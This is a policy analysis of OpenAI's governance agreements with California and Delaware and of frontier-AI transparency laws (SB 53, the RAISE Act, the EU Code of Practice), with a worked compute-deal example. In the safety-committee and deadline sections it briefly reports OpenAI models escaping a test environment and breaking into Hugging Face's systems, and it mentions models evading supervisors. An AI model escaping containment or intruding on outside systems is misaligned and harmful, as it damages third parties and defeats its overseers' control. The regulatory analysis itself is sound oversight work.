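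OpenAI did notify California. The agreement that followed relies on a broader law, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in California.

### The October 2025 agreements, clause by clause

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a separate Statement of No Objection the next day, on largely the same terms. Both leave the nonprofit in control through its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors. The California memorandum also requires OpenAI to report to the state.

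| Paragraph | What OpenAI reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| 19(a) | The nonprofit plans to consent to a change of control of the company | At least 21 days before |
| 19(b) | It plans to consent to a change in the company's mission | At least 21 days before |
| 19(c) | It plans to consent to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N shares | At least 21 days before |
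| 19(d) | It plans to consent to moving either headquarters out of California | At least 21 days before |
| 11 | Material changes to the safety committee's authority | In advance, with no number of days |
| 9 | The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and material amendments to it | Promptly |
| 17 | Progress toward the mission | At least once a year, in a public report |

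Delaware's statement has the same 21-day period for the first three but no clause on moving headquarters, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

The 21 days start only when California has a complete notice, with all the material facts. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. If OpenAI sent one at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, the period would start on Monday 8 March and the nonprofit could consent from 29 March. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and bill the nonprofit for them. The memorandum gives the attorney general time to object but no veto, so stopping a change would probably require going to court.

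The nonprofit has to approve more decisions than it has to report. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, create new shares that can vote for directors, or change its corporate governance guidelines. The reporting requirement in paragraph 19 does not cover these decisions unless they also shift control or weaken the Class N shares. A large compute deal needs neither approval nor notice, and neither does a military contract unless it falls within the safety committee's powers.

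No clause makes the notices public or confidential. The attorney general could publish one, and a member of the public could request one under California's public records law, but that law lets the office withhold investigative files. After a change of mission, anyone could order a copy of the amended charter filed in Delaware, but by then the nonprofit would already have consented.

The annual report under paragraph 17 is the only one of these documents that OpenAI has to publish. This requirement goes further than Delaware's benefit-corporation law, which requires a statement to shareholders every two years. But the memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain beyond progress toward the mission. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, though the first was not due until late October.

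### What the safety committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board, not the company's. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and gets the information its directors receive. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, over a month before the deadline.

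How much power the committee has depends on documents outsiders can't read. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority in a written consent of 15 September 2024, and the memorandum quotes one phrase from it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. California gets a copy of that contract, but the public does not. Whether the committee could have blocked the Pentagon agreement of February 2026 depends on how the contract defines "safety and security".

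The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to notify the attorney general of safety incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and they may have discussed the incident at one of those meetings, but neither side has to publish what they discuss.

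### What regulators and the public knew, and when

The public knew the outline of OpenAI's plans for most of the process but did not see the final terms until the deal closed.

| Date | Event | Who could see it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| By October 2024 | Delaware starts its review | Delaware and OpenAI; the press had reported that OpenAI wanted to restructure |
| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate nonprofit that would not control it | Everyone |
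| 23 January 2025 | The press reports that California is investigating the plan | Everyone |
| 23 April 2025 | The press reports that former employees have asked both attorneys general to block it | Everyone |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI decides that the nonprofit will keep control | Everyone |
| 15 May 2025 | OpenAI answers the petition in a letter to California | California; a copy later appeared online |
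| September 2025 | Both attorneys general warn OpenAI about safety after the deaths of ChatGPT users | Everyone |
| 10 and 13 October 2025 | OpenAI gives California notice of the deal | California |
| 27 October 2025 | California and OpenAI complete their memorandum | California and OpenAI |
| 28 October 2025 | The deal closes, and Delaware publishes its conditions | Everyone |
| 17 November 2025 | OpenAI signs its 2024 return, which mentions only the new name | Anyone who asked for a copy |
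| 1 December 2026 | The press reports the 2025 return | Everyone |

The dates of the three press reports in early 2025 come from Charity Navigator, which rates charities. Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that the two offices issued their September warning in a public letter, which called the deaths "unacceptable" and promised to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission.

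OpenAI closed the deal 18 days after its first notice to California. If the 20-day rule had applied without a waiver, the deal could not have closed before 30 October. The short notice matters less because the attorney general's office had already been investigating for at least nine months and had seen documents and arguments that nobody outside had read. OpenAI's letter of May 2025 refers to matters it had already "discussed in detail with your office".

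The private talks seem to have had an effect. When OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, it credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. But the former employees' petition had come out 12 days earlier, so the regulators' influence is hard to separate from that of the public campaign.

The closing also revealed some of OpenAI's new terms with Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder. Fortune (2025) reported the same day that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. No charity rule required either company to publish these terms.

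### What Musk's lawsuit added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it in its early years, first sued the company in February 2024. He accused it of breaking a "Founding Agreement" to develop AI for humanity's benefit. His complaint attached no signed contract with that name and relied on emails and the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. Musk dropped the suit in June and filed another in federal court that August. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in 2026.

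The case has produced more evidence about decisions than about contracts. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, testified before the trial that the board discussed at the time a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The press reported an approach then, but the public had no sworn account until his testimony came out in autumn 2025. Even a listed company would not have had to report such talks on Form 8-K, because they never led to an agreement.

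At the trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. It had also caused other delays by asking for more data, and nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, and neither Form 990 nor the memorandum would have revealed it. Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed or why.

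A lawsuit is an unreliable way to make agreements public. The parties exchange documents under confidentiality orders, and most become public only if a party relies on them in court and the judge does not seal them. Lawyers choose documents that help their case, so a contract that matters for safety may stay confidential if it has no bearing on what Musk was promised.

### Critics and replies

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony partly answers this criticism by describing two occasions when the nonprofit's committee asked for a delay, but it does not show that the nonprofit would overrule the company when doing so would cost the company a great deal of money.

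The Not For Private Gain coalition checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, often because nothing suggested a breach. The rest were doubtful, only partly met or not yet due. The coalition presumed compliance with the 21-day notice clause because it knew of no event that would have triggered it. But it had no way to be sure, since OpenAI could have filed a notice without the public hearing of it.

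The coalition was most worried about staffing. It found no sign that anyone worked full-time on helping the committee's part-time directors oversee the company. It also objected to Taylor's testimony that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" while the company "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so this may have been loose phrasing rather than a statement of policy. Either way, the coalition wants OpenAI to publish in its annual report the committee's written powers, the contract language that defines them, and an account of when the committee used them.

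It also wants confirmation that these rights would survive a stock market listing. If the listing required charter changes that weakened the Class N shares, both attorneys general would have to get 21 days' notice. A registration statement would probably give the public its first full description of the arrangement, and SEC rules might require OpenAI to attach the safety committee's contract.

OpenAI has defended the structure in general terms but has been less willing to discuss the details. In its letter to California, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petitioners' legal arguments would fail under a fair account of the facts. It set aside their arguments about the reach of the attorney general's authority. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI's position is that the nonprofit can do more good if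 it keeps its shares and its control while the company grows. But OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle's questions, or CalMatters' questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, as LAist reported.

The attorneys general have replied to critics mainly by promising to enforce the agreements. California's Rob Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom", in remarks quoted by Not For Private Gain. Both offices can ask for documents that no journalist or investor could demand. The agreements don't require them to explain their reasons if they conclude that OpenAI has kept its promises.

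## What AI transparency laws require, and how fast

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware bind only OpenAI. California and New York also have laws that apply to every large developer of frontier AI models, listed or private, and the EU's AI Act has covered such developers since August 2025. These laws set deadlines as short as 24 hours, but the deadlines concern dangerous models. None of the laws requires a developer to report a compute deal or a military contract. The closest requirement is New York's, which from January 2027 will make large private developers tell the state who owns them.

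### Who has to comply

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered company is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

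New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, including both thresholds. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

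The revenue threshold leaves out developers that spend heavily but sell little. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. If it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to report safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell New York who owns it. Signing a $10 billion compute deal would not change these duties. If Alphabet bought the company, Safe Superintelligence would immediately become a large developer, because the test combines the revenue of companies under common control.

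The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk" and states the developer's duties in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns those duties into specific steps and deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways.

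### The deadlines

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of a safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
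| Follow-up reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Material change to the safety framework | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days | Send to the regulator within five business days of confirming it |
| Review of the framework | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise |
| Report on a new model | By release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
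| Update on the most capable models | None | None | Every six months, with exceptions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | No separate summary |
| Notice that a model crosses the computing threshold | None | None | Two weeks |
| Statement of owners | None | Every two years, and when certain things change | None |

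The safety framework is a document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must put the framework on its website. In the EU, signatories send the full document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

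Suppose a developer new to the EU rules learns on 1 March 2027 that a model it is training will cross the threshold. It has until 15 March to notify the Commission and until 12 April to settle its framework, or earlier if it plans to release the model before 26 April. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

The laws differ most on stolen models. In California and New York, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If hackers copied Claude's weights and nobody got hurt, Anthropic would not have to report the theft to either state unless the harm amounted to a catastrophe. Under the Code, it would have to report the theft within five days of learning that its model was involved. As a listed company, it would also have to report a material theft on Form 8-K, but OpenAI would not.

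The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows the same difference. California would have required a report only if someone was hurt, the damage was enormous, or the models had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident would fit more easily into the Code's five-day category, which includes serious cyberattacks.

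The EU deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harms, such as those to health or property. The state laws have no equivalent to the EU's updates every four weeks and final report, which the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. Under the state laws, a developer that learns more "may" amend its report.

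Most of these reports stay out of public view because California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws (Counsel Stack, for the California section). California officials may share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, but SB 53 gives no such permission for internal-use summaries. New York can share both with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed sending the confidential reports to other states through a platform that state financial regulators already have.

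The internal-use summaries cover the catastrophic risks from the copies of a model that a company runs for its own research, such as a model evading the people supervising it. These copies are one of the subjects missing from securities filings. The company doesn't have to state in the summaries how many copies it runs or how much computing power they use.

### Compute deals

A compute deal does not itself trigger a report under any of the three laws, but it can lead to the EU's two-week notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks run from the day a model crosses the threshold or from the day "it becomes known" that it will. The legislators explain, in text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing up front, so a developer can know before training ends that a model will qualify.

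Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about 29. A developer that plans to train on such a cluster for a month knows well before it starts that it will pass both thresholds.

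The notice is still a poor substitute for a report on the deal. It concerns a particular model, so a developer that rents the chips to serve customers has nothing to report. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, which doesn't require the supplier's name, the price or the date when more capacity arrives. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but the list would not reveal whose data centres trained them.

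Officials could learn more from other parts of the EU system. The AI Act requires developers to record the computing and time they used for training and to show the AI Office these records on request. Under the Code, a developer's framework must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far. The developer must write a Model Report on the risks of each new model, describing in general terms the "techniques and assets" it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. A new data centre could be one of those assets, though a developer could read the phrase as covering only data and software. A developer may also need to write a new Model Report if it runs a model with much more computing and this makes the model materially more capable.

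In California, the attorney general might learn of a secret deal from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop staff responsible for managing critical safety risks from reporting certain dangers. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. For example, if a supplier's staff could copy the weights of a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon, a security employee who knew this could report it despite any confidentiality clause in the supply contract. The protection would not cover an employee whose only concern was the size of the contract.

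New York could go further without a new statute because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state office that runs it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A proposed successor would also give the state reasons to collect information about computing. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November that the successor would require independent audits and might limit the computing that AI companies use.

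### Government contracts

Both state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on them. Terms that a developer negotiates with one customer are not generally applicable. If the Pentagon obtained permission for a use that the ordinary policy forbids, the report could list only the ordinary policy and still be accurate.

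A model that a developer built only for the Pentagon would probably need a report too, because releasing a model means making it available to a third party for use. The developer could redact the report to protect national security, but it would have to describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as national security allowed, and keep the unredacted report for five years. A model that an agency received mainly to evaluate would not count as released.

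The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity. Neither state therefore requires a developer to assess the risks of government uses under contracts like OpenAI's February 2026 agreement, which lets the Defense Department use the company's models for all lawful purposes.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a classified contract barred the developer from telling anyone about an incident on a military system, the developer could argue that it didn't have to tell California. The state would then have no notice of the incident or of the contract that overrode its law. The word "strictly" should keep the exception narrow, and a clause that merely made compliance awkward would not be enough. The amended RAISE Act has no such exception, so New York would have to argue such a conflict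 under ordinary principles of federal supremacy.

The Code is more useful here, though it was not written with contracts in mind. A signatory's framework must describe whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence the company's decisions to develop or release models. Each Model Report must describe whether such input informed the decision on that model. If OpenAI limited a new model to partners that the US government had vetted, as Protect Democracy alleges it agreed to do, its Model Report should mention the government's role in that decision. The European Commission might therefore learn more about the American pre-release access framework than members of Congress have. But US national security law could require OpenAI to redact the part about the government's role, and the Commission would have to keep the rest of the report confidential.

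### Changes of ownership

California and the EU don't require a report when a developer changes hands. The new owner's decisions can still become public quickly, because a large developer in California must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. New York's law has the same rule. If a buyer completed a takeover on 1 March 2027 and dropped a testing commitment from the framework on 10 March, the developer would have to publish the new text and the justification by 9 April. Cutting the safety team's budget without changing the framework might not trigger the rule, though failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

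Of the three, only New York requires a statement of owners. Section 1428 of its General Business Law bars a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement's required contents depend on whether the company or its ultimate parent is listed.

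A private developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it at the time of filing or did so in the previous five years. A listed developer must name only those who own 50 per cent or more. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the size of each stake, although the state can ask for more information on its form. The passage on past owners refers to "such owner" without mentioning an owner earlier. The phrase presumably means the developer, but the state may need to clarify this.

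OpenAI would have to name its nonprofit foundation and Microsoft, which each held roughly a quarter of the company after its October 2025 restructuring. It would not have to name most of the investors in its autumn share sale. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, more than three times the largest amount OpenAI was seeking to raise by December. A Gulf state fund could invest several billion dollars without being named.

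Which owners Anthropic had to name in New York depended on when it filed. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported, nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading. If Anthropic had filed before trading began, it would have had to name owners of 5 per cent or more, probably including Amazon and Google. It would also have had to list past owners, including FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, which sold a stake of nearly 8 per cent in 2024. From 19 November it had to name only owners of 50 per cent or more.

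The higher threshold makes sense if other rules already require disclosure of who owns listed companies, and mostly they do. But Schedule 13D doesn't cover non-voting shares, so a supplier could hold a large non-voting stake in a listed developer without either rule requiring its disclosure.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has anyone to name. Its founders' company has a majority of the general votes but only one share. If an "interest" means votes, New York should receive that company's name. If it means a share of Anthropic's value, the list may be empty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power is to elect directors, might not appear under either reading. xAI would name SpaceX.

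A developer must renew the statement after two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model is transferred or there is a material change to the information in the last statement. The transfer clause covers the model, not the company, so SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 might not have counted as a transfer, because xAI could have kept its ownership of Grok. The takeover would still have changed the list of owners, which is probably a material change.

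Some ownership changes would not affect the list. If an investor's stake rose from 4 to 6 per cent, the developer would have to add the investor's name. If the stake then rose to 40 per cent, which could give the investor effective control, the name would already be listed. Unless the state's form asks for percentages, the developer could argue that nothing in its statement had changed.

A transfer probably restarts the two-year renewal period, though the law doesn't specify this. A developer that files on 15 December 2026 has to renew by 15 December 2028. If it transfers a model on 1 June 2027, it has to renew then, and its next routine renewal would probably fall on 1 June 2029 instead.

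The law also doesn't set a deadline for renewing the statement after a transfer or a material change. The developer needs a current statement to operate, so in principle it is late as soon as the change happens. After notice and a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The attorney general might also seek up to $1 million for failing to submit a required document. These penalties are small for a company that raises billions, but operating without a current statement would also be illegal.

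New York must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law doesn't expressly require the state to publish the owners' names. It exempts incident reports from the public records law, but not ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request a statement, and the developer would have to argue that its owners' names were confidential business information to keep them private.

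### The federal rules that Trump withdrew

For a little over a year, US government policy was to collect information about computing directly. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing very large models to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it, who owned and possessed the model weights, and the results of safety tests. The default threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which California and New York later adopted.

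The order also required any company that acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. This requirement was much closer to a duty to report compute deals than anything in the state laws or the EU rules, and it could have applied to private and listed developers alike.

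In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, a proposal to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to report qualifying activity from that quarter and any planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The proposal was less clear about whether renting a cluster counted as acquiring or possessing it. If only the owner had to report, the government would have known where the machines were but not necessarily which developer used them.

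The reports would not have been public, since the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information. They would not have covered government contracts or sales of shares, although a company would have had to report who owned its model weights. Supporters saw the reports as a way to give officials advance notice of AI developments. Critics objected to using a law meant for national defence as a general tool to regulate software.

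President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted the quarterly rule. Three days later he ordered agencies to review their actions under the revoked order and remove barriers to AI development. The revocation ended the federal government's plan to track large computing clusters just before the biggest compute deals began.

### The proposals of 2026

Most proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI focus on testing and on the power to stop a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department. Officials could ask for code, weights, training data and other details of training. The bill doesn't single out supply contracts, government contracts or owners.

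On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would change. Until it does, it is unclear how much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive. Losing New York's ownership statement would matter more to outsiders than losing confidential incident reports, which a federal agency could collect instead.

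Anthropic's chief executive went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these proposals would require labs to report contracts or owners. But evaluators inside a lab could see how it divides its computing power, and a government would need advance notice of a training run to block it.

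The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a ban on superintelligent systems and on those with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would find it difficult to enforce the pause without knowing who has enough computing power to break it, so it would probably need reports much like those Biden required.

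The Trump administration also opposes many state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act unless Congress or a judge intervenes.

### Compliance so far

The public can easily check whether developers meet some of these duties. In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it. Anyone can compare a developer's published framework with its reports on new models.

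In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only when such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, Fortune reported. The dispute was over how to read the framework, an ambiguous document that OpenAI had written itself. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI's reading because the framework was public, but they could not do the same with the targets in Anthropic's supply contracts, which were redacted.

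There is no comparable evidence on incident reports. California's emergency services office must produce its first summary of them, with anonymised and combined information, from 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. Until California's summary comes out, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents to the state or none.

On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines under the act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and only its attorney general can sue.

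The European Commission could begin enforcing the EU's AI rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can now demand information, require access to a model or order the model's withdrawal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so the Code's deadlines do not bind Meta directly.

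Voluntary disclosure of computing was poor before the state laws took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), scored 13 AI companies on 100 measures of openness. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may reflect tougher criteria. Training compute was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about, and ten of them published no key information on energy use, carbon emissions or water. IBM scored 95, which suggests a company can publish far more than its rivals and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete to train the largest models, so it gives away less by describing its computing than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

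## One deal followed through every rule, and how a better rule might work

Securities law, procurement rules, charity law and AI safety laws each cover part of a developer's business. Applying all four to one set of agreements shows what none of them covers.

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 a private AI developer signs two agreements. The first is a ten-year, $40 billion compute contract with a listed cloud provider, which also agrees to buy 6 per cent of the developer's voting shares. The second is a $150 million prototype agreement with the Defense Department. A nonprofit controls the developer, much as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI.

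A few more assumptions determine which rules apply. The developer is valued at $100 billion, so the provider pays $6 billion for newly issued shares. The developer spends $6 billion a year on computing, and the contract will supply two-thirds of that computing. The developer earns more than $500 million a year and has trained a model above the California and New York thresholds. The two companies notify the antitrust agencies on the day they sign, and the share sale closes on Monday 8 February. All the organisations use the calendar year for their accounts.

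| What | Who reports to whom | Developer private | Developer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agreement, announcement | Defense Department to the public | 4 January, if it follows past practice | Same |
| Share purchase, antitrust notice | Both companies to the agencies, in confidence | At least 30 days before closing | Same |
| Compute contract, provider's summary | Provider to the public, Form 8-K | 8 January, if material to the provider | Same |
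| Compute contract, developer's summary | Developer to the public, Form 8-K | No duty | 8 January |
| Share sale | Developer to the public | 19 January, on Form D, without the buyer's name | 8 January, on Form 8-K |
| Owners | Developer to New York State | Provider's name, once the sale closes on 8 February | Only owners of 50 per cent or more |
| Provider's stake | Provider to the public, Schedule 13D or 13G | No duty | 16 February |
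| Defence agreement, database entry | Defense Department to the public | About 4 April, under department policy | Same |
| Compute contract, redacted text | With a quarterly report | Provider, by 10 May, if material to it | Developer too, by 10 May |
| Nonprofit's annual return | Nonprofit to the tax agency and anyone who asks | As late as 15 November 2028 | Same |
| Either signing, under AI safety laws | Developer to California, New York or the EU | No duty | No duty |
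| What the military may do with the model | Nobody | No rule discloses it | No rule discloses it |
| Split of computing between training and customers | Nobody | No rule discloses it | No rule discloses it |
| Provider's access to the model's weights | Nobody | No rule discloses it | Only if the filed contract covers it and the developer leaves it unredacted |

### What the public would learn

How much the public learns in January depends mainly on the provider's size. If the provider is a specialist like CoreWeave, a contract worth $4 billion a year transforms its business, and by 8 January anyone can read who signed and the main terms. If the provider is as big as Amazon, the contract adds less than 1 per cent to its sales, and it can argue that it has nothing to report. The developer's Form D would then show only that someone had bought $6 billion of its shares. Unless the developer went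 public, no securities rule would ever require either company to publish the $40 billion contract, even though the developer could train the same models as in the first case.

New York's officials would learn the provider's name in February because the stake is above 5 per cent, but they wouldn't if it were 4.9 per cent. The nonprofit's tax return could arrive 681 days after the signing and would add almost nothing. It would list the developer as a related organisation, perhaps with a smaller percentage holding, and leave out both agreements.

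If the developer were listed, it would have to publish its summary of the compute contract by 8 January, whatever the provider's size. But it would still not have to disclose the defence agreement, because $150 million is 0.15 per cent of the developer's value and very few investors would care. The rules would also not require it to disclose the permitted military uses or the split of computing, the two facts a safety regulator would probably ask about first.

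### Material to investors, or to safety?

Some proposals would bring large private developers into the securities system. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argued for reversing the 2012 changes that let companies with thousands of owners stay private. They would also add an item to Form 8-K for material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, modelled on the one for cyberattacks. They preferred materiality to investors over technical thresholds because legislators, courts and investors already understand that standard.

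*Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, a newsletter essay by dornamoini, suggests basing registration triggers on measures such as valuation and revenue. A developer could then have to publish audited accounts and name its material contracts even if its shares were not listed. The essay claims this would need no new statute, which seems wrong because Congress wrote the shareholder thresholds into the Exchange Act and would almost certainly have to add a valuation test itself. The essay is more convincing on the limits of the idea, stating that securities law is the wrong tool for regulating AI safety.

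Evidence from Strauss and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They examined 7,856 AI-related Forms 8-K that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial matters, such as cloud commitments, model licences and financial results. Disclosure rules based on materiality to investors seem to reveal compute contracts reasonably well but hardly reveal risks at all.

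*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes choosing which companies to regulate by how much they spend on AI. Its sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under a compute threshold, regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate synthetic data, and developers could exploit the answers. US law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

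This approach suits contracts and ownership because neither is a property of a model. One of the paper's examples is a developer that secretly abolishes an internal governance mechanism, which a rule about models would miss. A spending test would also cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, if it spent enough, even though it sells too little to meet the revenue test in the state laws. The paper takes no position on which disclosures to require, so contract reporting would extend the idea. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

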